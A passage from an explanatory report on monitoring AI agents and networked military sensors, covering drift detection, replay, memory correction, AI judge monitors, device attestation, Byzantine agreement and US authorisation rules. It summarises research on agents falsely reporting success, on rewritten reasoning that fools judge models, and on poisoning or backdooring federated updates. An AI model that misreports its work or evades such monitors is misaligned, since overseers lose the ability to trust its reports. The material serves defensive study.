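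Software can prevent this by tagging each note with its source and whether it is an observation or an inference. A similar label could have exposed the chatbot's conclusion about the Chinese ship. Any note derived from an inference should also count as an inference. Software has to add these tags when the agent creates the note, but Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems seldom do so.

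They say that testers of such a system would need to show three things: that they can tell a change in behaviour from noise, trace it to a cause, and correct it everywhere it has spread. Their paper reviews 240 documented testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO, and draws on a dozen interviews, but reports no experiments. The experiments below used office, software and web tasks, and none used a military system.

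### Telling a change from noise

An agent's runs differ even when they start from identical inputs, and an early difference can alter every later step. Engineers therefore first need to measure normal variation. They run the agent many times on the same recorded night, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Each time, they record the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and messages.

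Suppose the agent sends its first drone to the bridge road in 14 of 20 runs. A week later, engineers repeat the test with the agent's current memory, and it does so in 10 of 20. The rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, but with so few runs the difference is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The engineers would need about 90 runs in each set to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change of this size. At ten minutes a run, each set would take 15 hours on one machine.

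An agent's overall success rate, like a detector's overall accuracy, can hide a serious problem. Richard and colleagues warn that it may mask severe instability on particular tasks. Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect engineers want to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, in which the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than this variation.

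Repeated runs require a test copy of the agent. In service, a monitor can instead compare how often the agent uses each tool. If *pⱼ* is the share of calls that went to tool *j* in the baseline period, *qⱼ* is the share in the recent period, and *mⱼ* is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ*/*mⱼ*) + ½ Σ *qⱼ* ln(*qⱼ*/*mⱼ*).

It is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 0.69 when they have no tool in common.

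| Tool | Baseline | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cameras | 50% | 30% |
| Radar tracks | 30% | 20% |
| Drone requests | 10% | 10% |
| Its own notes | 10% | 40% |

Here the divergence is 0.066, because the agent has begun to rely more on its notes and less on the sensors. Engineers should take the threshold for the divergence from the repeated whole runs, because the calls within a task depend on one another. If the 50 calls in each period were independent, chance alone would produce a value above 0.039 only about one time in twenty, so 0.066 would be strong evidence of a change.

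*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this type, developed at the bank Barclays. It logs memory reads, tool calls and messages between agents, then compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for the same goal, because planning a drone flight and summarising a night normally require different tools. According to Richard and colleagues, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to rank above those in another.

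Wang and colleagues report a high detection rate and few false alarms in 1,000 synthetic scenarios. A language model generated the agents' behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about agents in service. The monitor also depends on what the agent's software exposes. Some frameworks expose memory reads, but a thin layer over a vendor's interface mainly exposes actions. If the notes were stored on the vendor's side, the monitor would miss the increase in note-reading.

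### Tracing a change to its cause

Even a clear change in behaviour may be correct. Suppose the commander orders the agent to help keep enemy armour away from the bridge. A ford lies downstream, but a marsh separates it from the bridge. On Monday the agent recommends sending the drone to the bridge road, and on Tuesday it recommends the ford. Two events could explain the change.

| | Justified change | Misread order |
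|---|---|---|
| New item in memory | A report that enemy engineers have laid a track across the marsh | The order, condensed to "keep enemy armour from crossing the river" |
| Reason for choosing the ford | Tanks could now reach the bridge from there | Any crossing now seems important |
| Tool calls | Two camera queries, one drone request | Two camera queries, one drone request |
| Recommendation | Send the drone to the ford | Send the drone to the ford |

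The officer reads the same recommendation and the monitor calculates the same divergence in both cases. Richard and colleagues describe this ambiguity in an agent that coordinates several levels of command, where changing one priority gives subordinate units new tasks and spreads the uncertainty to them. They found several proposed measures of whether an agent has kept to its goal, but no standard one.

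A trajectory log helps if it records every note the agent retrieved. It will contain the report in the justified case and the condensed order in the other. But if the agent retrieved both, the log cannot show which one changed the recommendation. Richard and colleagues state this limit, and *DriftGuard* (2026) makes the same point about harmful actions, since a suspicious but irrelevant memory may appear beside the one that caused the harm.

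Engineers can separate the effect of the report from that of the condensed order by restoring the order's original wording and running the task again several times. If the agent still chooses the ford in nearly every run, the report is enough to explain the choice. If it goes back to the bridge road, the condensed order was needed to produce the change. A person still has to decide whether the report is credible and whether the commander would want the drone moved.

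*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay". One is to reconstruct the original run from stored responses, and the other is to give the recorded inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes how to do the first. Software stores each model response under a hash of the entire request, and during replay it looks up the stored response instead of calling the model. In a strict mode, the replay fails if, for example, part of the software reads the clock, and it identifies the event responsible.

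*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for an exact reconstruction:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are fixed.
- The agent software's own steps are deterministic.
- The log captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
- The replay checks the position and content of each request before it returns a stored result.

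Such a reconstruction can show exactly what the agent received on Tuesday, but it cannot test the effect of a note. If engineers restore the original order, the request changes and its hash no longer matches a stored response. They need a live model for this test, with the tools' answers held as they were on Tuesday, and repeated runs because the model's answers vary.

The edited agent may then ask about a road it did not ask about on Tuesday. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of answers is then insufficient and that the test needs a rule for unmatched calls. Engineers could answer these calls from an archive of camera pictures, or stop the run and count it separately. Richard and colleagues note that even a successful replay shows only that the recorded configuration is reproducible. The replay also leaves out any interaction that the log missed.

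Dabas and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of memory among these works. They wrote 105 synthetic tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and law, and gave each agent either no memories, neutral memories, or memories of a personal preference irrelevant to the task. In one task, the user's habit of skimming novels could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. The neutral memories served as a control to separate the effect of the preference from the effect of having any memories at all.

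With irrelevant preferences in memory, the eight models changed an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the tasks to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the tool settings. When the team swapped memories between tasks to remove this overlap, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another.

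The effect persisted with three common memory systems, which often dropped the context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction. In the valley, an officer might say "no drones tonight" because of high wind. If the agent saves this as "the officer does not want drones", it may stop recommending drone flights to confirm sightings, even in calm weather.

Testing 500 notes in this way, with 50 ten-minute runs for each, would occupy one machine for about 174 days. If the log shows that the agent retrieved only six notes before the change, testing those would take 50 hours. *DriftGuard* describes such tests as too slow to run on every retrieved memory while an agent is working, and proposes a faster detector to estimate each memory's effect. Removing notes one at a time can also miss the cause. If two notes contain the same error, removing just one may not change the agent's behaviour,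 so engineers have to remove both.

### Correcting every copy

Suppose a drone visits the mill at 09:00 and finds it empty. The agent saves "no depot at the mill", but the old note stays in its memory, and a later search may return either one. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that agents can hold outdated and updated memories without being able to tell which is valid. The software therefore needs a rule, such as replacing an older inference with a new direct observation. It also needs to restrict who can apply the rule, or an intruder could use false "corrections" to delete true notes.

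By 09:00 the error has spread. Two summaries mention the depot, the agent that plans artillery fire has copied one of them into its own memory, and someone has booked a drone to watch the mill. Engineers could restore the original agent's memory to its state at 02:00, but this would discard seven hours of genuine observations and leave the copy in the artillery agent's memory. A forward search through the lineage records would let them correct only what derives from the original note, but it would miss any copy that an agent did not record.

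Corrections also take time to arrive. If the artillery agent checks for updates every 20 minutes, it may recommend a strike on the mill before the correction reaches it. Richard and colleagues regard this delay as a key limit in command and control, because damage can accumulate before every copy has changed. Staff must also tell the people who read the summaries about the correction, including the officer who went off duty believing that there was a depot.

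Richard and colleagues suggest measuring how far an agent has moved from its approved behaviour by comparing it with a frozen twin, a copy with the approved model, settings and starting memory. The twin periodically receives a sample of the live inputs. If its answers differ from the agent's by more than normal variation, the difference shows the effect of what the agent has accumulated, but not which of them is right. If the twin lacks the report about the track across the marsh, it will keep recommending the bridge road after the ford has become the greater danger.

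Many of the methods in their review come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions.

### AI judges as monitors

People cannot read every trajectory, so some developers have another language model judge whether the agent did its job, based on the log and written criteria. Richard and colleagues cite one study in which an AI judge that gathered its own evidence was nearly as reliable as humans on software tasks. But in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none performed well on every type of task. Verdicts can also change when someone rewords the criteria without changing their meaning.

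Judges may also rely on an agent's account of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), cited by Richard and colleagues, reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions and screenshots unchanged can raise false-positive rates by up to 90%. The study tested nine judges on 800 trajectories from web tasks such as booking and shopping, and used a language model to rewrite the reasoning. In one case, an agent had clicked 31 March instead of 30 March. When the language model rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected the correct date, the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

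The 90% appears to be a relative increase. For the judge GPT-4o, the most damaging kind of rewriting was adding false claims of progress by the agent. It raised the false-positive rate by 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to 56%. Relative figures can make small changes look large. Another judge, o4-mini, had a 117% increase in one test, but this was only 7.5 percentage points, from about 6% to 14%.

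In this study, a "false positive" is a failed task that the judge accepts as a success. For a monitor that looks for failures, this is a missed detection, not a false alarm. With the rewritten reasoning, GPT-4o would miss about 56 of every 100 failed tasks instead of 29.

Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly: GPT-4o's increase fell from 27 points to 18. Hiding the reasoning removed the opportunity for deception, but it also lowered the share of real successes the judges recognised by up to 13 points. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling success from failure, so a monitor that used them would raise more false alarms. The judges were 2025 models or older, and the agents could not alter the websites they used, so the exact rates may not apply to a current military agent.

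Judges can fail without any rewriting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether they could distinguish real successes from an agent's false reports of success. On tau2-bench, a simulated customer service test, no judge scored an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving one of the best judges the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as evidence of completion, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

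Richard and colleagues therefore consider judges better suited to exploration and to choosing cases for review than to certification. Some failures can be detected without a judge. If the agent in the valley checks drone availability twelve times and then reports that a drone is on its way, an ordinary program can search the flight system for a booking.

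## Monitoring nodes that are cut off or captured

Most checks on the forty vehicles need a connection, just as a program needs one to search the flight system for a booking. Hills, jamming and deliberate radio silence all interrupt contact. Between contacts, the monitor has only each vehicle's last attested state. Monitoring such a network can be "continuous" only in the sense that the gap between measurements has a known limit and every result is labelled with its age.

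### The age of a check

Suppose vehicle 17 reports to headquarters at 06:00 and again at noon. At 11:59, headquarters' latest evidence about it is almost six hours old. If an intruder alters the vehicle's detector at a random moment between those reports, an average of three hours will pass before the next report. The detector will process 10,800 pictures in that time, and the crew and nearby vehicles may act on the results.

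The chance that a vehicle has an undiscovered compromise is roughly the rate of compromise multiplied by the average age of its last report. Suppose again that intruders compromise one vehicle per 1,000 vehicle-days. With six-hour reports, the average age is three hours, so the chance that at least one of the forty vehicles has an undiscovered compromise at any moment is about 40 × (3/24) / 1,000, or 0.5%. With reports every minute, it would be about one in 70,000. These figures are too low if the enemy knows the schedule, because he can compromise a vehicle just after the 06:00 report and then jam the noon report.

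A check at noon also misses malicious software that arrived at 07:00 and erased itself at 11:00. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, address this by separating the time between measurements, *T_M*, from the time between collections, *T_C*. Protected code on the device measures its memory on a schedule and stores a record,

*t*, H(*memₜ*), MAC(*K*, *t* ‖ H(*memₜ*)),

where *t* is the time, *memₜ* is the content of the memory and *K* is a key that other software cannot read. If vehicle 17 measures itself every minute, it can deliver 360 such records at noon. At 72 bytes each, they take up 26 kilobytes. Malicious software can delete records, but it cannot forge them, so it leaves a gap. The clock needs protection too, or an intruder could turn it back and replace a bad measurement with a later good one.

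Frequent measurement shows when the change happened, though the alert still doesn't reach headquarters until noon. If the records are good until 09:14, staff can keep the detections made before then instead of discarding the whole morning's.

Software that stays for only 20 seconds can still avoid a measurement taken at the start of every minute. If the vehicle measures at a random moment within each minute instead, it has about a one in three chance of detecting a single visit and a 98% chance of detecting at least one of ten. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes a design called TRAIN, which uses hardware to record the last time anything wrote to program memory. An intruder who restores the original program still changes the recorded time. TRAIN is for microcontrollers with at most 64 kilobytes of memory, far too little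 for an image detector, and the prototype linked only three devices.

Frolikov and colleagues also point out that checking devices at different times leaves a gap. If vehicle 3 passes a check at noon and vehicle 4 passes at 12:10, an intruder may have compromised vehicle 3 in between, so the two results do not show that both vehicles were sound at the same time. TRAIN therefore makes all devices measure themselves at one agreed moment. Vehicles with accurate clocks could do this without radio contact and deliver the results later.

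### Checks on the vehicle and at headquarters

Vehicle 17 can carry out many checks alone, but some changes become visible only when headquarters combines its data with other reports.

| Subject | What the vehicle can check alone | What needs a wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Detector file | Whether it matches the latest approved list on board | Whether officials have since withdrawn that version |
| Pictures | Whether brightness and confidence scores match a stored baseline | Whether one vehicle has changed or all forty |
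| Position | Whether satellite navigation agrees with the wheels | Whether several vehicles report the same spot |
| Identity | Whether its own key works | Whether a second device is using that key |

Local checks are most useful against faults and drift, because an intruder who controls the vehicle's main computer can switch off any check that runs on it.

A vehicle also needs instructions for operating without contact. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander describes the approach of his company, Scaleout, which sells software for training models across separate sites. A disconnected node keeps running its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. A drone follows a pre-approved failsafe, such as returning or landing. Hellander says that in a public demonstration with the arms maker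 BAE Systems Bofors, image recognition ran on board at −18°C without a connection. These are a vendor's statements, and the demonstration he describes involved running a model, not detecting a compromised one.

### What fits through a weak link

The basic telemetry is small. Suppose each vehicle sends a 32-byte hash and an 80-byte histogram every minute. The histogram could hold 20 counts of four bytes each, showing how many detections fell into each band of confidence scores. The forty vehicles then send

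40 × (32 + 80) × 8 / 60 ≈ 597 bits a second,

or about 0.6 kilobits. A 64-byte signature and 28 bytes of addressing on each message raise this to about 1.1 kilobits. Sending every picture, at 200 kilobytes each, would take 64 megabits a second, about 100,000 times as much as the hashes and histograms.

One vehicle could send six hours of stored hashes and histograms in 34 seconds over a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio link. It can therefore catch up quickly after a period of silence, which is useful because frequent transmissions help an enemy locate it.

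Histograms cannot replace the labelled random sample used to measure accuracy. Sending 100 pictures a day for that sample would average 1.9 kilobits a second across the fleet, about three times the load of the basic telemetry but still small.

### Checking many devices together

Headquarters could attest forty vehicles one by one, but attesting thousands of small drones this way would be slow, and some vehicles can reach headquarters only through others. *SEDA* (2015), by Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, presented the first scheme for attesting a whole group.

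1. Before deployment, the operator signs a certificate with each vehicle's approved hash. Neighbouring vehicles exchange certificates and agree on a shared key.
2. Headquarters sends a fresh random number to any one vehicle. That vehicle starts a numbered session and contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs, forming a tree. Each vehicle joins a session only once, so it cannot be double-counted.
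3. Each vehicle measures its own software with protected code and sends the result to its parent in the tree. The parent compares it with the certificate and adds up the results from further down.
4. The starting vehicle signs the totals and its own hash. Headquarters accepts the result only if all 39 others took part and passed.

Asokan and colleagues simulated groups of up to a million devices and found that, in tree-shaped networks, running time grew only logarithmically with the number of devices. This speed matters less for forty vehicles, because an ordinary server can check their signatures in well under a second. For them, the main benefit is that a vehicle behind a ridge can be attested through its neighbour.

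The basic scheme reports only totals, so it shows that a vehicle failed but not which one. One extension lists the failures, and another checks a random sample. For groups of more than 100,000 devices, a 9% sample estimates the share of sound devices to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, but it would miss a single compromised device 91% of the time.

SEDA also assumes that every device is reachable and that the connections between devices stay the same during the check. It counts a silent device as compromised, so one vehicle in a tunnel makes the whole group fail the check. *PADS* (2018) criticises this requirement for full connectivity. In PADS, devices exchange results whenever they meet until they all hold the same list, which headquarters can collect from any of them. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues,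 2024), a review of 40 such protocols, reports that PADS also distinguishes unresponsive devices from unhealthy ones. *ESAU* (2026) proposes an untrusted cloud server as the verifier, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists intermittent and lossy links as a threat to the attestation of small drones.

### Physical capture

SEDA's security proof covers software attacks. An enemy who captures vehicle 17 and extracts its keys can forge the results for that vehicle and every vehicle below it in the tree. If 12 vehicles report through it, the enemy can forge 13 of the 40 results. The enemy can also copy the keys into other devices. In SIMPLE+, a design that Ahmadi and colleagues describe, all devices share the same two keys, so capturing one device exposes the whole group.

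Separate keys limit the damage to the captured vehicle only if each vehicle also signs its own report. When vehicles combine their reports along a tree, Asokan and colleagues suggest that each vehicle's parent and grandparent should both check it. This works as long as the enemy does not capture two neighbours.

Hardware that resists copying has a similar limit. A physically unclonable function derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, so the chip doesn't have to store the secret in memory. But *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) acknowledges that someone who holds the drone can run the function and recover that drone's secret. Other drones' secrets remain safe, and those drones reject the captured one once a ground station revokes it. In the valley, somebody would first have to notice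 the capture, and a vehicle that had just gone out of contact would not receive the revocation for six hours.

Several protocols try to detect captured devices by checking whether any have gone offline. They assume that an enemy must take a device offline for some minimum time to extract its keys, as *slimIoT* (2018) describes in its account of earlier work. In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), devices regularly pass each other a new secret, called a heartbeat. A device must prove that it has the current heartbeat before it receives the next, so one that misses a heartbeat while offline can't receive later ones.

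This method does not work for vehicles that are out of contact for six hours. If extracting the keys takes 30 minutes, each vehicle needs a heartbeat at least every 30 minutes, and any vehicle that loses contact for longer, for example behind a hill, will look captured. Neighbouring vehicles could exchange heartbeats over short-range radio instead, which would help a convoy but not a vehicle on its own. The method also cannot detect a capture if the enemy keeps the vehicle's computer running.

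Silence alone does not show what has happened to a node. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study based on interviews and a workshop, warns that enemy interference can be hard to distinguish from system failure. It recommends that NATO maintain rehearsed secondary systems for passing information. If a vehicle goes silent, a voice call on another radio might establish the cause faster than any protocol.

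### Agreement when some vehicles lie

If the fusion node is unreachable, the vehicles may have to decide among themselves whether the north road is clear. A captured vehicle could tell half of them "clear" and the other half "blocked". Computer scientists call a component that can misbehave in any way, including this one, Byzantine. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who proved that if messages carry no proof of what others said, *n* participants can reach agreement despite *f* liars only if

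*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Forty vehicles can therefore tolerate 13 that send false messages. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) explains the smallest case of this limit, in which two of three participants accuse each other without proof and the third cannot tell which to believe.

Signatures relax the bound on how many participants can lie. If vehicle 17 signs both "clear" and "blocked", any two vehicles can prove that it lied by comparing the messages. Lamport and colleagues show that honest participants can agree despite any number of liars if messages cannot be forged.

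However, this result requires a known limit on how long messages take. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks in which a limit exists but nobody knows it in advance. In such networks, tolerating *f* liars again takes at least 3*f* + 1 vehicles, and according to Decentralized Thoughts this holds even if everyone has trusted keys. This is because a vehicle in a group of forty cannot wait for more than 27 answers, since 13 liars may never reply. But the 13 missing answers may come from honest vehicles on slow links, and then the 27 contain 13 lies and only 14 honest answers. With 39 vehicles, the split would be 13 to 13. Since an enemy with a jammer can delay messages, a force should plan on the stricter bound. Ten vehicles that are cut off beyond a ridge and must decide alone can tolerate only three liars.

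### Forty copies of one model

The vehicles can agree on a wrong answer. All forty run the same detector, so if new paint defeats it, they can all report that the road is empty, with valid signatures and matching hashes. No vehicle is falsifying its report, but for this purpose all forty are faulty, rather than 13.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes the same problem with a shared false input. When an enemy spoofs one drone's satellite navigation, that drone sends the same false position to all the others. The swarm already agrees on that position, so protocols against Byzantine faults do not correct it.

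Shared errors also reduce the value of extra vehicles. If the errors of any two vehicles have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* vehicles is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, forty vehicles are worth about 3.1 independent vehicles, and no number of further copies can raise this above 3.3.

Using different models would help, but the fleet would need at least four to keep any one model's failure within the limit of 13, because three groups of 13 cover only 39 of the 40 vehicles. Four detectors would require four approvals and four sets of baselines, so comparisons with radar and tests on the force's own vehicles would take less work. Identical models also make capture more damaging, because an enemy with one vehicle can test paint schemes against its detector until they find one that works on all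 40.

### Retraining across nodes

A weak link also makes it hard to collect pictures for retraining. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own pictures and sends only the changes in the weights. A server averages these changes and returns the new model. Hellander says that in Scaleout's approach, software selects the most useful pictures, a person labels them, and the new model can run beside the old one before an operator approves it. He advises against uncontrolled retraining during a mission. Such retraining would also leave each of forty vehicles with a different detector, and none of the detectors would have an approved hash.

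A plain average gives one dishonest site great influence. Suppose 39 sites report that a weight should rise by 0.02, and one reports that it should fall by 4. The average is a fall of 0.08, but the median is still a rise of 0.02. Replacing averages with medians is a simple form of robust aggregation, which limits the effect of extreme updates.

Robust aggregation can also discard correct reports. If only three vehicles have encountered the new paint and report a rise of 0.5, while the other 37 report no change, the median is zero and the three vehicles' finding does not reach the rest of the fleet. Encryption that hides each site's update from the server makes robust aggregation harder, because the server cannot easily compare the updates.

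Published studies differ on how well defences work against false updates. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg reported in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that attackers could defeat several robust methods by keeping their false updates within the normal spread. With 20% of the participants, equivalent to eight of the forty vehicles, they halved an image classifier's accuracy and could also plant backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that simple defences work well under realistic conditions, but they were considering very large commercial networks, where an attacker controls perhaps one device in a thousand. One captured vehicle in forty is 2.5%, or 25 times that share. Both studies used small research models, so a force would have to measure the effect on its own detectors.

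### Classification and coalition boundaries

The monitor cannot reach some nodes because of rules rather than distance. Suppose the vehicles' network is unclassified and the fusion node is on a secret one. A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, may connect the vehicles' network to the secret one. Ordinary attestation then fails because the monitor on the secret side cannot send its random number to the vehicles. Scheduled self-measurements need no request, so they still work as long as both sides have trustworthy clocks.

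The same barrier can hold up alarms going the other way. If a secret radar shows that vehicle 17's reports are false, staff on the secret side can discount them but may need permission to tell the crew. Messages that cross often pass through a guard, a computer that checks and sometimes reformats them. Reformatting breaks the original signature, so the guard has to verify that signature first and then add its own. An intruder who controls the guard can alter any message that passes through it.

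Allies may also refuse to share the evidence behind a check. An exact software version can reveal known weaknesses, and a list of thresholds shows an attacker how to stay below them. SEDA could partly solve this because its verifier does not need to know which software the devices run. Asokan and colleagues had in mind outside maintenance staff who check a factory without learning its configuration. Similarly, an ally could prove that all 12 of its sensors run software that its own officials certified. The receiving force would still have to trust those officials' judgement, and the two would have to agree on how old a result may be and who must be told when a sensor fails.

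## Continuing authorisation and the response to an alarm

An ally's certificate, a matching hash or an accuracy figure has no effect until somebody acts on it. In the US military, an authorising official decides whether the risk of running a system on a network is acceptable. If it is, the official formally accepts it by granting an authorisation to operate (ATO), which the official can later withdraw.

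### From a dated approval to a continuing one

Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, an ATO usually lasted up to three years. The developer documented security controls such as encryption and logging, assessors tested them, and the official signed an approval with an end date. The framework also called for monitoring during those years, but most of the effort went into getting the approval. If the force in the valley updates its detector every week, the vehicles will run about 156 versions in three years, and the assessors will have seen only one of them unless somebody reopens the assessment.

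In February 2022 the Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, issued a memo on continuous authorisation, which makes repeated dated approvals unnecessary. An organisation has to demonstrate three abilities to get one:

- It monitors its security controls continuously, and the official can see their current state.
- It can detect an attack and respond to it in something close to real time.
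- It builds software through an approved, largely automated process that scans the code and records every component.

The official therefore approves the organisation's way of working as well as its product. In the valley, the official would approve the depot's method of building and testing detectors. That approval would then cover each weekly version whose records show that it passed every step.

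The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Pentagon announced in September 2025, extends this approach to a system's whole life. It has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Developers have to plan security during design, and testers stress the system before it reaches full capability. Automated monitoring starts when the system joins the network, and dashboards and alerts replace the periodic report during operations. The announcement also listed ten principles, including automation and the reuse of other organisations' assessments, but it did not set a numerical threshold for sufficient evidence.

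Both schemes were written for software security, and neither directly tests whether a model still suits its surroundings. When the enemy repaints its trucks, every security control on the vehicles stays in place and the dashboard shows no change, although the detector's accuracy has fallen from 78% to 62%. An authorising official could address this by attaching conditions to the approval. For example, the detector's authorisation might lapse if accuracy on the random sample of labelled pictures drops below 75%, or if the latest sample is more than two weeks old.

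### The Army's memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype of NGC2, the Army's new command-and-control system, lacked such evidence. In an internal memo written on 5 September 2025, Chiulli therefore called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Reuters saw the memo and reported on it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which BNN Bloomberg published.

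Chiulli reported that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever that user's clearance or task, and that no log recorded what users did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes a further passage in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

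These gaps would have disabled most of the monitoring methods that depend on records. If a false truck appeared on the fused list, any user could have added it, and without a log staff could not find out who did. They also could not trace which recommendations a compromised account had affected. They could still hash an unassessed application to confirm that it had not changed, but they would not know whether it was secure to begin with.

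Anduril, which led the prototype, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but this statement did not cover the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and reducing security flaws.

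Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a more specific explanation from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who said the company had turned on features that its software already had but that the initial prototype did not include. If so, the same software can be auditable or not, depending on its settings. A monitor that hashes only the program files would miss the difference, so the approved baseline has to include the configuration too.

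Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how Chiulli had raised the concerns. He told reporters that people should discuss such problems instead, because writing memos slows the Army down. But a continuing authorisation depends on a record of what was wrong, who accepted the risk and when somebody fixed it. A conversation leaves no such record, though it may well get a missing log fixed sooner.

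By the desert exercise of July 2026, Army officials were describing a different system, in which every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined it. The officer who described the incident did not give the outcome, so the account shows that the tools can isolate an application, but not whether the quarantine was justified. Soldiers at the exercise also reported more ordinary faults, telling DefenseScoop that hardware overheated and that connections failed fairly often (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026).

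### What Congress has required

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious prompts, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report on them to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

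It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. Section 1512 does not require it to publish the policy or the report, so it could have met both deadlines without any public sign.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers tampering by adversaries, poisoned data, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Pentagon must write the framework's best practices into procurement rules. The assets contractors must protect include model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model in service, so the framework would cover the monitor as well as the detector. The section sets no completion date for the framework and requires only a progress update within 180 days.

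*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team to develop a standard method of assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports the Pentagon's operations or functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with over 100,000 users, would almost certainly qualify. The method must include performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models, but the section does not explicitly mention tampering or monitoring in service. Unless the team adds monitoring to the method, an assessment in December 2027 could become another approval tied to a single date.

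The House added an incident-reporting programme to its bill for fiscal 2027. According to MeriTalk, the programme would require the Pentagon to report, track, analyse and remedy incidents and vulnerabilities in its AI systems, from development to operation. The bill would also extend trials of near-real-time monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms and have the Pentagon try the same tools in command-and-control systems. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk.

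Congress was still negotiating the bill's final text in late November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). By then the Democrats had won both chambers for the next Congress, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain. The main disputes were over total spending and Iran, so the reporting programme could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

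A separate Senate bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would make AI suppliers report problems themselves. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand put it forward in October. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that it is material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had given was still accurate. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

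A seven-day reporting limit is long for a model in continuous use. If the developer of Claude or another model took the full seven days to report a flaw, a force that approved 340 targets a day would approve about 2,400 in that time. The seven days start only when the developer judges the flaw to be material, so a slow internal review could delay the report much longer.

### British and NATO rules

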